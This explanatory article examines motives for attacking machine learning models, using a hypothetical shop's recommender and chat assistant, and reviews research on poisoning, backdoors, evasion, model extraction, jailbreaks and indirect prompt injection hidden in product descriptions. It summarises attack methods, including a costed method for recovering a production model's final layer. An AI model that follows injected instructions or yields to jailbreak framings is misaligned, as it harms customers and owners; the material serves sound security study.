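# Why people attack machine learning models: motives from curiosity to competitive sabotage

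## How machine learning models are attacked

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. People can therefore interfere with a model in unusual ways, such as slipping misleading examples into its training, showing it inputs that it misjudges, or rebuilding it from its answers. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such interference and the defences against it. The field grew out of work in the mid-2000s on spam filters and computer worm detectors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that more than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024.

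An attack here means a deliberate act that makes a model behave, reveal information or fail in a way its owner does not want. The owner is the organisation that develops or operates the model. An attack need not be malicious. A student who coaxes a chatbot into swearing has attacked it, and so has a saboteur who ruins a bank's fraud detector.

### A shop and its two models

An online shop might use a model to recommend products. The model's training data is a log of what customers viewed, bought and rated. During training, a program repeatedly guesses which product a customer chose next and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, to improve its guesses. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model. After training, each time a customer opens a page, the shop's website sends the model a query containing the customer's recent purchases, and the model returns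 an output, a ranked list of ten products. The shop retrains the model every week on the newest purchases, so what customers do today affects next week's recommendations.

The shop also runs a chat assistant, which uses a large language model, a model trained on a huge amount of text to generate text. When a customer asks for a quiet kettle, the assistant reads product descriptions and reviews and writes a reply. NIST would call the recommendation model predictive AI and the assistant generative AI.

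### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves worse or differently. An attacker can poison the shop's model by opening fake customer accounts. Each account rates the target product and also some unrelated products, so that it resembles a real customer's account. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes this pattern as standard. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) divides these attacks into push attacks, which promote a product; nuke attacks, which demote one; and random vandalism, which makes the recommendations as wrong as possible until customers stop trusting and using the model.

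It is hard to tell from fake ratings whether a seller is promoting his own goods or trying to demote somebody else's, because an attacker can push one kettle off a recommendation list by raising the ratings of other kettles. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) mentions competitors as targets, but these are other sellers, and the attack harms their products. A rival shop that wanted the whole recommendation model to fail would be a different kind of attacker, and its victim would be the shop that uses the model.

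An attacker needs only an ordinary account, or a few hundred of them. Attacking the language model behind the assistant may not need even that, because developers collect training text from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker might buy lapsed web domains that a public dataset still points to and replace their content. The attacker also needs little text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports on 72 language models, trained from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. The documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which in this case made the model produce gibberish. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, and 250 were enough at every size from 600 million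 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers normally train a model further before release, which might remove such a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed backdoors through that further training in small models, and some survived. The models never produced the attacker's output in a test of ordinary requests for shell commands, so an owner who tested only ordinary requests would have noticed nothing.

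Vassilev and colleagues nonetheless say poisoning is difficult in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. The difficulty probably depends on whose data the owner trains on. The shop trains on strangers' data every week, which gives them an opening they wouldn't have at a hospital that trains only on its own scans.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model's weights unchanged and alters an input so that the model gives the wrong output. For example, a seller of counterfeit watches might retouch a product photo until the shop's model classifies the watch as genuine, even though customers would see no difference in the photo.

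How the seller finds the right alteration depends on what he knows. If he has the model's weights, he can calculate a small change that alters its output, which researchers call a white-box attack. If he can only send queries, he can use a black-box attack, and a seller's account gives him enough access for either of two methods. He can try altered versions and watch the outputs, which typically takes under 1,000 queries with recent techniques, according to Vassilev and colleagues. He can also train a substitute model, work out the alteration there and hope that it works on the original, as it often does.

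Attackers outside laboratories often use much simpler methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and his co-authors examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector was uncertain about and found 100 adversarial examples, which used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. A crude technique is therefore weak evidence that an attacker was acting only for fun.

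### Model extraction

Model extraction uses a model's answers to reconstruct it or learn its hidden properties. *LLM4MEA* (2025) works this out for recommendation models that return nothing except a ranked list. The attacker invents a set *X* of purchase histories, sends each history *x* to the shop's model *f*ₜ, and records the list that comes back. He then trains a copy *f*ₛ to give the same lists:

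$$f_s^{*} = \arg\min_{f_s} \sum_{x \in X} L_{dis}\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big)$$

The term *L* measures how far two rankings differ, so training adjusts the copy to minimize the total disagreement over all the invented histories. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Owners sometimes permit distillation and sometimes forbid it.

The copy will not have the shop's weights. Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that exact extraction is impossible, and a further result that guaranteeing even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive. These results do not rule out a copy that is good enough. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites researchers who recovered a small credit-risk model from a commercial service with 1,150 queries in ten minutes, again needing only an ordinary account.

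Attackers copy models for different purposes. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) lists unauthorised replication and the building of further attacks, which the attacker can rehearse on the copy because he has full access to it. Vassilev and colleagues say that extraction is often a step toward other attacks rather than an end in itself. The model's owner could not tell from the queries alone which purpose the attacker had.

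### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The chat assistant is vulnerable to two attacks that don't apply to the recommendation model. One is a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A customer might present a forbidden request as role-play, or translate it into a language that the safety training barely covered. The attacker is the user, who needs no access beyond the chat window.

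Prompt injection works through material that the model reads. For example, a seller might hide instructions in a product description. An assistant that reads the description while answering a customer's question then follows the instructions as if the customer had given them. Language models are prone to this because they receive instructions and data together as one run of text. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, and use the shorter term for some attacks by the user as well.) The attacker doesn't have to talk to the assistant, only to control something it will read, such as a review or a public web page. The attack often harms the customer more than the shop.

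### Who can reach what

Some attacks require permissions that no customer or seller has. An employee might change the weights or the training code, or a supplier might deliver a model with a backdoor. In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard listed eleven kinds of intentional attack and judged whether each violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. Seven do not, including evasion, poisoning and model stealing, because the attacker sends queries or data just as a legitimate user would. The other four do: a malicious provider recovering a customer's training data, an attacker tampering with a model on its way to the user, a provider planting a backdoor, and conventional exploits of the surrounding software. The list predates the widespread use of chat assistants, but by the same test jailbreaks and most prompt injections would not involve a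 violation.

When owners publish a model's weights, anyone can alter a copy and remove its refusals without insider permissions. The change affects only that copy, not the owner's own service.

A person can act on a motive only if he has the access it requires. Someone curious about how the assistant behaves needs only a free account. Someone who wants the shop's recommendations to fail for every customer has to reach the training data or the weights, because a jailbreak affects only one conversation. A dismissed engineer may have a strong grievance but no more access than a customer, if the shop revoked her permissions in time. A rival company can pay for thousands of accounts but normally won't have an insider's permissions unless it recruits someone. Many attacks need only an account, so knowing what access an attack required often rules out few suspects.

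### What NIST's taxonomy classifies

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's objective, with three objectives for predictive systems and four for generative ones. Their wording is close to this:

| Objective | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | "disrupt the ability of other users or processes to obtain timely and reliable access" to the system's services | disrupt others' "timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality" |
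| Integrity violation | force the system to "misperform against its intended objectives and produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective" | force it to misperform and "produce output that aligns with the attacker's objective" |
| Privacy compromise | cause "unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information" | "gain unauthorized access to restricted or proprietary information" |
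| Misuse enablement | (no such objective) | "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use" |

Under NIST's categories, random vandalism against the shop's recommendations is an availability breakdown, because indiscriminate poisoning makes the model useless to everyone. Pushing one kettle up the list is an integrity violation, and a jailbreak is misuse enablement. Extraction is a privacy compromise even when it exposes no personal data, because that category also covers confidential information about the model itself.

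Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, that these classes overlap, since model poisoning alone has three separate identifiers. They instead sort attacks by technical method, which is tidier for practitioners but even further removed from the attackers.

NIST's scheme defines attackers' objectives by what an attack does to a system, or "in terms of the system properties they seek to violate", as its executive summary puts it. It mentions motives, meaning people's reasons for attacking, only in passing. For instance, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that an owner might ban users whose intentions appear malicious, and they observe that poisoning tools made to help artists protect their copyright could do harm if other people used them. The same is true of the recommender literature, where *Securing Recommender System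 via Cooperative Training* calls push, nuke and vandalism "intents", though each of them names a result. This approach is mostly adequate for an engineer deciding which vulnerability to fix first, but it doesn't explain why someone would create fake accounts to attack a recommender.

Suppose that several hundred fake accounts wreck the shop's recommendations for a week. A student might have opened them to find out how many it takes to break the model, a seller expelled by the shop might have done it to hurt the business, or a rival shop might have done it to win over disappointed customers. NIST's taxonomy puts all three attacks under availability breakdown, although the student wanted to learn how a system works, the seller to harm its owner, and the rival to weaken a competitor. The student could have stopped once he had his number, and would have learned as much from a test copy of the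 model. The seller wanted the damage itself, while the rival benefited only if the customers who left came to it.

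## What a motive is, and how it differs from a goal, an intent and an incentive

A motive is a person's reason for attacking, such as curiosity, money or a grievance. A goal is the specific result they want from the attack, such as a wrong classification or a copied capability. In law, intent means that someone deliberately acted or brought about a result, whatever the reason. An incentive is a feature of the situation that rewards an attack, whether or not anyone acts on it. The student, the expelled seller and the rival shop all used fake accounts with the immediate goal of breaking the recommendation model, but their motives differed.

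In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) distinguish motive from goal in a similar way. They interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoke bad output from language models. They define a goal as a future event that someone can work towards and measure, and a motivation as an accumulation of past experiences that drives someone to want that goal. Measurability is the more useful part of this distinction. The student can check whether 300 accounts were enough, and a person copying the shop's model can measure how often the two rankings agree, but nobody can measure in the same way whether revenge is complete.

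A motive can concern the future as well as the past. The part about past experience fits a grievance well, since a grievance is about something that has already happened, but it fits the rival shop less well, because the shop attacks for the customers it expects to win. Inie and colleagues mostly spoke to people who attacked models out of interest and enjoyment, and they define the activity as non-malicious, so they had little occasion to test the distinction on a saboteur.

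The line between goals and motives is also blurry. The rival wants bad recommendations so that customers leave the shop, wants them to leave so that they come to it instead, and wants their business for the money. Each of these reasons except the last is another goal. One workable rule is to consider what the attacker would give up. The rival would drop the attack if a cheap advertisement brought in the same customers, so the bad recommendations are only a goal.

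### One act, three people

Suppose the shop's chat assistant is free for customers, but the shop pays a supplier for every reply. Over one weekend, three customers each run a program that sends the assistant 100,000 queries. The first is curious about what it will refuse. The second wants the replies as training data for an assistant he plans to sell. The third, a seller the shop has expelled, wants to make the shop's bill as large as possible. Their goals are a map of refusals, a copy of the assistant and a large bill, and their motives are curiosity, money and revenge. All three act deliberately, and the shop's free, unlimited access gives them the same opportunity.

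Each of the four notions can also change while the others stay the same. Two people might share the goal of copying the assistant but have different motives, one wanting to sell the copy and the other wanting to give it away because she thinks no company should keep such a model to itself. The expelled seller could have kept his motive and chosen a different goal, such as filling the shop's reviews with misleading text.

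Intent concerns whether a person meant to do what they did. Suppose two curious students both want the map of refusals. One deliberately sends 100,000 queries. The other means to send 1,000, but a bug in her program sends each one a hundred times. They have the same motive and goal, and the shop gets the same bill, but only the first student intended to send 100,000 queries. Inie and colleagues make a related distinction between whether a user is trying to get harmful output and whether any harm follows. In everyday speech, "intent" often just means purpose, but its legal sense is narrower.

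Incentives are part of the situation. If the shop limits each customer to 50 free queries a day, the expelled seller is as angry as before but has lost an easy way of acting on it. Before the limit, every customer could have run up the shop's bill, including the many who had no wish to. Routine activity theory, from criminology, makes a similar distinction. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) summarises the theory in a review of research on why people commit computer crimes. Under the theory, a crime needs an attractive target, a motivated offender and the lack of a capable guardian, all at once. The motive belongs to the offender, and the other two conditions are part of the situation. The review does not always keep to that division, and its summary of motivations lists a perceived low risk of punishment alongside curiosity and revenge. A low risk may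 explain why someone went ahead with an attack, but they must already have wanted something from it.

### Three tests

Money is an awkward motive because it covers so many different attackers. It could drive the person who copies the assistant, a seller who wants his kettle recommended, and the rival who wants the recommendations to fail. Three questions help separate these cases.

1. Does the attacker need the model to keep working?
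2. Is the owner's loss the end, the means or a side effect? It is an end if the attacker wants it for its own sake, a means if he wants it for what it brings him, and a side effect if the attack would serve him just as well without it.
3. Who gains?

| Reason for attacking | Must the model keep working? | Owner's loss | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Usually, while the attacker explores | Side effect | The attacker, who learns something, and the owner if he reports it |
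| Recognition | Until an audience has seen the result | Usually a side effect, but a means if embarrassing the owner is what impresses people | The attacker, in the eyes of that audience |
| Copying | Yes, until the copy is finished | Side effect | The copier and whoever uses the copy |
| Biased answers | Yes, and people must go on trusting it | Side effect | The person or firm that the answers favour |
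| Revenge | Only if the chosen harm depends on it | End | Nobody, beyond the attacker's satisfaction |
| Protest | Usually not | Means of putting pressure on the owner or drawing attention | The cause, and people who may not know the attacker |
| Competitor sabotage | No | Means of winning customers or time | The competitor |

Strictly speaking, copying and biased answers are goals rather than motives. They have their own rows because the motive behind them is usually money, and a single row for money would have grouped them with sabotage.

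The motives differ most in the column on the owner's loss. If the shop's customers bought less but didn't go anywhere else, the attack would satisfy the expelled seller but not the rival. Unlike either of them, a protester who attacked because the shop trains on customers' private messages has a reason to stop if the shop ends that practice. Someone seeking revenge may carry on anyway. Protesters are often angry as well, and then the owner's loss can be both a means and an end in itself.

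Whether the attacker needs the model to keep working is a less reliable guide to his motive, because it depends as much on his goal. The seller who runs up the shop's bill wants revenge, but he needs the assistant to keep working through all 100,000 queries because the shop pays for the replies.

Copying is hard to classify when the copier competes with the owner, because the owner's loss looks like the means to the copier's gain. A company that copies the shop's assistant and undercuts the shop will take some of its customers. But the copy would still be worth having if the company traded only in a country where the shop has no customers, and sabotage would then be pointless.

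Asking who gains is easy to misuse, because a rival benefits from any failure of the shop's model, even an accidental one. All three questions are about what the attacker wants, but an observer usually sees only what happened. For example, a clumsy attempt to copy the assistant might crash it for everyone, even though the copier needed it to keep running.

### Typologies of hackers

Researchers on computer crime were sorting attackers by motive long before language-model chatbots appeared. In *The Development of a Meaningful Hacker Taxonomy*, Rogers (2005) proposed eight types, including novices looking for thrills, disgruntled insiders seeking revenge, "old guard" hackers who enjoy an intellectual challenge, and information warriors motivated by patriotism. He arranged them on a circumplex, a circular diagram that places similar types close together and opposed types across from each other.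 Position around the circle represents motive, and distance from the centre represents skill. A journal version, *A Two-dimensional Circumplex Approach to the Development of a Hacker Taxonomy*, followed in 2006.

Ryan Seebruck's 2015 weighted version can show several motives for one type of hacker, and it gives more space to people who hack for political or social reasons. *Hacker types, motivations and strategies* (Chng, Lu and colleagues, 2022) merges 11 earlier typologies into 13 types and seven motives. *Primary drivers for teenagers' illegal hacking* (Savka, 2025) lists the seven as curiosity, money, notoriety, revenge, recreation, ideology and sexual impulses.

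These schemes agree on a lot, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because each drew on earlier ones. Rogers combined his own 1999 model with two other authors' work and called his diagram a foundation for future testing. He also complained that many of the studies in the field relied on popular media and personal observation. Moeckel (2019), in *Examining and Constructing Attacker Categorisations*, points out that Seebruck introduced no new data, and Chng and colleagues deliberately worked from existing typologies. The appearance of revenge in every scheme is therefore closer to one repeated observation than to several independent ones.

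Moeckel instead built a typology from more than 200 public documents about fraud in digital banking. One of her eight profiles is the supporter, such as a money mule who moves stolen funds for a gang but isn't technically an attacker. Her summary of the common types in the literature doesn't include supporters, which suggests that new data could change the other typologies too.

Curiosity, notoriety, revenge and ideology readily apply to attacks on models. Skill, which is half of Rogers's diagram, is a poor way to classify these attackers, because anyone who can write a sentence can try a jailbreak, and a bored teenager and an intelligence agency might type the same thing. The types also mix motives with access. "Insider" describes what a person can reach, and Moeckel's insiders may want either money or retaliation.

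Commercial attackers fit these frameworks worst. None of the 13 types in Chng and colleagues' framework is a competing company, although "digital pirates" might cover some people who copy models. The framework also has only one financial motive, which doesn't distinguish copying an assistant from ruining one. Rogers describes highly trained "guns for hire" who specialise in corporate espionage, but his circle has no place for the client who pays for it.

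### Lists of objectives

AI security frameworks describe attacks on models much better than hacker typologies do, but they tend to list effects where they should list motives. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) present 19 objectives under a heading about the "why" behind attacks and define them as attackers' "ultimate goals or motives". One objective is Communication Compromise, which means intercepting, altering or impersonating communications between an AI system and its users. A fraudster might intercept a customer's chat to get a card number, and a journalist might do it to prove that it can happen, so this shared objective isn't the ultimate goal of either.

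Another of Cisco's objectives is Goal Hijacking. Chang and colleagues say an attacker can achieve it by direct prompt injection, which may redirect a model towards objectives the attacker has defined. Classifying an attack as Goal Hijacking therefore still leaves out the attacker's own objective. This does little harm to the framework's main purpose, to help companies decide what to test and defend first, but it would matter if someone took the number of attacks under each heading as evidence of why people attack.

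The same thing happens in O'Reilly's *Attack Motivations*, a chapter in a book on protecting neural networks, which sorts motivations into evasion, influence and confusion. Evasion means hiding content from automated analysis, which a spammer or someone avoiding surveillance might want to do. Influence is closer to a motive because its definition includes personal, commercial or organisational gain. Confusion means creating chaos to discredit or disrupt an organisation, but this category doesn't distinguish an attacker who hates the organisation from one who competes with it.

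### Mixed, changing and hired motives

People often have several reasons for attacking. Edwards and colleagues report a 2018 survey by Hyslip and Holt of people who used booters, websites that rent out the means to flood a target with internet traffic. The 230 people who answered the question about motives could give more than one:

| Reported use of the service | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
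| Testing a system | 60% |
| Research | 49% |
| Testing their own abilities | 47% |
| Affecting an online game or an opponent in one | 41% |
| Hacktivism | 26% |
| Someone hired them | 19% |
| Affecting a business competitor | 11% |

The shares add up to 253%, so the average respondent gave about two and a half reasons. The respondents were not attacking models, and they were a small fraction of the roughly 59,000 account holders the researchers contacted. The most common answers were also the most respectable. The figures don't prove that any single attack had mixed motives, because someone might have used a booter for research in March and against an opponent in May.

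When an attack seems to have two motives, it helps to ask whether the person would have gone ahead with only one of them. A student who breaks the shop's model and tells his friends may have acted from curiosity and a wish to impress. If he would have done it without telling anyone, curiosity was enough. He may also have needed both motives, in which case an explanation that leaves one out is wrong.

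Motives can also change midway. Edwards and colleagues describe a case study of six Chinese hackers whose histories included innocent motives for hacking. When the target is a model, the motive could change without any change in the queries. The customer exploring the assistant's refusals might realise after 40,000 queries that he has the beginnings of a useful training set, and send the remaining 60,000 to finish it. It is more accurate to assign a motive to each stretch of an attack than to the person, which is another difficulty for typologies, because they sort people.

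When an attacker is hired, both the attacker and the client have motives. Suppose the rival shop pays a freelancer to ruin the recommendation model. They share a goal and both act deliberately, but the freelancer wants his fee, which he keeps even if no customer changes shops, while the rival wants the customers. A full account includes both motives, but the client's explains why this shop was attacked, since the freelancer would presumably have broken any model for the same money. In the booter survey, 19% said that someone had hired them and 11% that they wanted to affect a business competitor, but the published shares don't show whether any respondents gave both answers.

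The rival could also pose as the shop and tell the freelancer that the job is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. The freelancer would do the same work for the same fee, so his motive would be unchanged, but he would no longer intend to harm an unwilling owner. In other cases the attacker has no wish to attack at all. Edwards and colleagues cite Dutch case files in which the motives included coercion by others.

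### Whether the motives form a spectrum

Writers on hacking have often ranked attackers from mild to severe. A poster from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, shows a "continuum" from script kiddies (novices using other people's tools) through hacktivists and thieves to cyber-terrorists. O'Reilly's *The Hacker Motivations* gives a reason for such an ordering. It names four motives (revenge, profit, pride and curiosity) and holds that each leads to a different severity of attack because the motive determines how much damage the hacker intends.

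Someone seeking revenge wants to cause damage and a curious person usually doesn't, but the damage that follows can be quite different from what they wanted. Inie and colleagues recall the worm that brought down the early internet in 1988, which Robert Tappan Morris is said to have created "simply to see if it could be done". An angry customer, by contrast, might cause nothing worse than one rude conversation with a chatbot.

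Motives can't be clearly ranked by intended damage either. For attackers who copy a model or bias its answers, the owner's loss is a side effect, so these motives would rank beside curiosity at the mild end, even though a good copy might harm the owner far more than an act of revenge. Revenge and competitor sabotage have no fixed order. A rival may want only enough bad recommendations to make customers look elsewhere, and an expelled seller might be satisfied with one humiliating screenshot or want to bankrupt the owner. "Spectrum" reasonably describes how much harm an attacker wants, which can vary within any one motive, but the motives themselves differ in kind.

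Rogers rejected the single line as "inadequate" for a related reason: it cannot show how skill and motive interact. A study in Machande's *Development and testing of a dimensional typology of cyberdeviance* gives some empirical support for using more dimensions. Its 268 participants rated 16 kinds of online misbehaviour on five dimensions, and the ratings yielded three subtypes. The participants rated behaviour rather than motives, so the result is only indirect evidence about motives. The shop's attackers show the problem with a single line more directly. More curiosity would have led the student to open more fake accounts, but it would not have made him want the shop's customers, as the rival did.

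## Curiosity, play and recognition

Curious attackers want to find something out about the model. Playful attackers enjoy the attack itself, and those who seek recognition want other people to think well of them. These motives often occur together, but different things satisfy them. The student who broke the shop's recommendations was curious, so he had no reason to continue once he knew how many fake accounts it took. If he had been playing, he might have continued until he got bored, and if he had wanted recognition, he would have needed someone to tell.

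People also attack models to get something the model withholds, which is a different motive from curiosity even when the queries look the same. A customer who talks a shop's assistant into revealing a discount code wants the discount and may not care how the assistant works.

### Interviews with people who provoke language models

The most detailed evidence on these motives comes from 28 interviews that Inie and colleagues conducted in December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They stopped when new interviews added little to their categories. The participants included professors, students, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Nearly all were men;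 the researchers approached twelve people who were not, but only four agreed to talk.

The study uses grounded theory, so the researchers built their categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis. They deliberately reported their findings in words instead of exact counts, with "most" meaning more than 14 participants, "many" meaning 7 to 13, and "some" meaning 4 to 6.

Most participants attacked models in their own time, mainly because they found it interesting or enjoyable. One described wondering whether a model would do a certain thing, then spending an hour or two on trial and error in a sort of trance. Most also did it for fun. One wanted a model to write a fight scene between two fictional characters, but it wrote a story in which they discussed their feelings and hugged, which he liked better. Others played games with a fixed objective, such as getting a model to explain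 how to raise the dead.

Many participants were also worried about harm. One wanted to show the public, and the head of OpenAI, that nobody had these systems under control. Inie and colleagues classify this concern as an intrinsic motive, alongside curiosity and fun, but it fits poorly there because it is closer to protest than to play. Someone who breaks a model as a warning is using the attack to bring about a result, and would presumably lose interest if the warning were no longer needed.

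The extrinsic motives were work and social credit. Some participants were professional red teamers or researchers, and others hoped to be. The man who described the trance also said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many mentioned social credit, but only after the interviewers asked directly about outside rewards. For one participant with a background in improvised comedy, publishing the results and answering the replies was part of the play, so separating play from social credit in his case would be artificial. Participants were also careful not to take credit for other people's jailbreaks, a norm similar to the one scientists have about discoveries.

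Inie and colleagues looked for interviewees who shared their attacks openly, which anyone stealing data or planning a fraud had good reason not to do. People who post their results are also more likely than others to enjoy an audience. All the participants described themselves as harmless, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. The interviews are good evidence that curiosity and fun are enough to make people attack models for hours without pay, but they don't show what share of attackers have those motives.

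### A survey of ordinary users

A survey of British chatbot users comes closer to measuring how common these motives are. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, using a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week. Excluding people who didn't finish, rushed through the questions or failed a quality check left 906 regular users.

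Grosse and Ebert avoided asking people whether they had "jailbroken" anything, since many would not apply the word to themselves. They asked whether the chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request, and then whether the user had tried to make it produce what it had refused. Of the 351 people who had met a refusal, 231 had tried to get past it, which is about two thirds, though Grosse and Ebert don't give that figure. They describe the 231 as a fourth of users in one place and 28% in another. The first figure is right if the base is all 906 users (25.5%), and the second if it is the 834 whose answers about refusals they report (27.7%).

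Respondents could give more than one reason:

| Reason for trying | People | Share of all 906 users | Share of the 231 who tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring capabilities or boundaries | 129 | 14.2% | 56% |
| Fun or entertainment | 121 | 13.4% | 52% |
| Getting the refused information | 120 | 13.2% | 52% |

Each motive applied to just over half of the jailbreakers. Grosse and Ebert report only the shares of all users, which could easily make each motive seem rare among jailbreakers.

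The reasons often overlapped. According to the paper, 191 people named one reason, 65 named two and 38 named all three, but the 191 must be a mistake, because these counts add up to 294 and there were only 231 people. Subtracting the other two counts and the two people who wrote in their own reasons leaves 126 with a single reason. Of the 120 people who wanted the refused information, 38 also named both other reasons, so at most 82 wanted only the information. At least 147 of the 231, or nearly two thirds, were therefore exploring or amusing themselves, at least in part.

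This definition of a jailbreak is very broad. It covers a person who rephrased a request because the chatbot had misunderstood it and a novelist who needed a gory scene, both of whom appear in the written answers. The list of reasons was also short, with no option for impressing other people or for hurting anyone. A respondent who posted a screenshot to make his friends laugh would probably have ticked "fun". The option about exploring boundaries was added late, at the suggestion of people who tested a draft of the questionnaire, and became the most popular answer, so a recognition option might have been popular too.

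Grosse and Ebert wonder whether most of what they found should be called "exploring a new technology" rather than jailbreaking. That name would fairly describe many of these users' motives. But they also point out that an assistant with access to a company's payroll might reveal a salary to an employee who was only exploring. The assistant's owner therefore still has to defend against it.

One reason so many people try this may be that it takes no special skill. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats in a collection of 2.2 million conversations, some of them from events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They measured features such as vocabulary, predictability and readability, and only three of 36 comparisons between types of conversation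 showed more than a negligible difference. They could not judge people's intentions at this scale, so they counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic. This weakens the comparison, because a polite jailbreak would count as normal and a customer swearing at the bot would count as an attacker. The result does fit what Inie and colleagues heard from participants who had no technical training.

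### Probing a model to learn how it works

Some curious attackers want to answer a specific question. OpenAI and Google released their large language models without disclosing even basic facts about them, including their size. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could work out one of these facts from the models' answers.

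The method depends on how a language model chooses its next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. It computes the scores in a last step that multiplies a short list of internal numbers by a large table of weights:

$$z = W \, g(p)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *g*(*p*) is the list of *h* internal numbers, *W* is the table, and *z* is the list of scores, one for each token. The model's width, *h*, is much smaller than its vocabulary. For example, one version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. So although each *z* contains tens of thousands of scores, the lists can vary in only *h* independent ways. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists from different prompts can use standard linear algebra to count these independent ways, which gives the width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose true width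 is 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

The commercial services let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features to rebuild the full lists of scores, which the services did not provide. Finding the width of OpenAI's small models cost about $1 in queries for ada (1,024) and about $2 for babbage (2,048). Recovering the whole table *W*, up to a mathematical transformation that they could not remove, cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the tables would cost $2,000 and $8,000 but did not extract them.

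*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* acknowledges that what its attack recovered, a model's width and last layer, had little practical use. The width gives a rough idea of the model's total size, and the last layer might help with some later attack, but the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer. Their stated motive was to prove that model stealing works on the largest commercial systems and is more than an academic worry. A companion post with the same title (2024) adds that they found the method in 2020 and left it alone until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on services like ChatGPT. The post also mentions the "bad reputation" of adversarial machine learning, whose attacks had rarely seemed to matter outside the laboratory. The researchers were probably also seeking recognition, for their field as much as for its members.

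Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor of OpenAI. Someone who knew only who had sent the queries and what they had recovered might well have suspected a rival of preparing a copy, which is a separate, business motive for extraction. The researchers' conduct counts against that suspicion. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything, told every vulnerable service they knew of (including Google's), deleted the data, and withheld the GPT-3.5 widths at OpenAI's request. Because they had permission, they also avoided the question of legal protection that researchers face when they probe without asking.

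The owners cooperated, and OpenAI confirmed that the recovered widths were correct. The researchers warned both companies in December 2023, about 90 days before publication, and both used the time to restrict queries that combined the two features. This made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. The restrictions also affected customers who had been using the features together for ordinary purposes, such as controlling the form of the model's output. These customers ended up slightly worse off even though the attackers were curious people who took great care.

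### Competitions and bounties

Model owners now pay people to do what Inie's participants did without pay. In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long challenge in which participants tried to make AI agents (language models that can use tools and take actions) do specified harmful things. The UK AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports several leaderboards and a $171,800 prize pool, with rewards for the most successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model.

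These rewards sometimes encourage attacks that curiosity alone would not. A person who wants to know whether an agent can be fooled learns a lot from the first success and little from the fiftieth, but a prize for the total number of successes pays for both. Organisers also choose the objective. Inie and colleagues wonder whether this changed how people attacked in HackAPrompt, an earlier contest in which nearly every level had the same target phrase. Contestants' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what would have interested them without a contest.

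*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition in which 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models, or about 585 each. Their attacks succeeded 8,648 times, in roughly 3% of chats. A few people probably held far more chats than the average, while many gave up early. Anyone who keeps going through hundreds of failures must enjoy the activity, want the prize or care about the ranking, but the totals don't show which.

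The organisers of both contests hid the models' names from participants. In the later contest, they did this to prevent bias in which models people chose, but it also limits attacks motivated by hostility. The contest admits people with any motive, but someone with a grudge against one developer, or a job at its competitor, can't target that developer's model without knowing which one it is.

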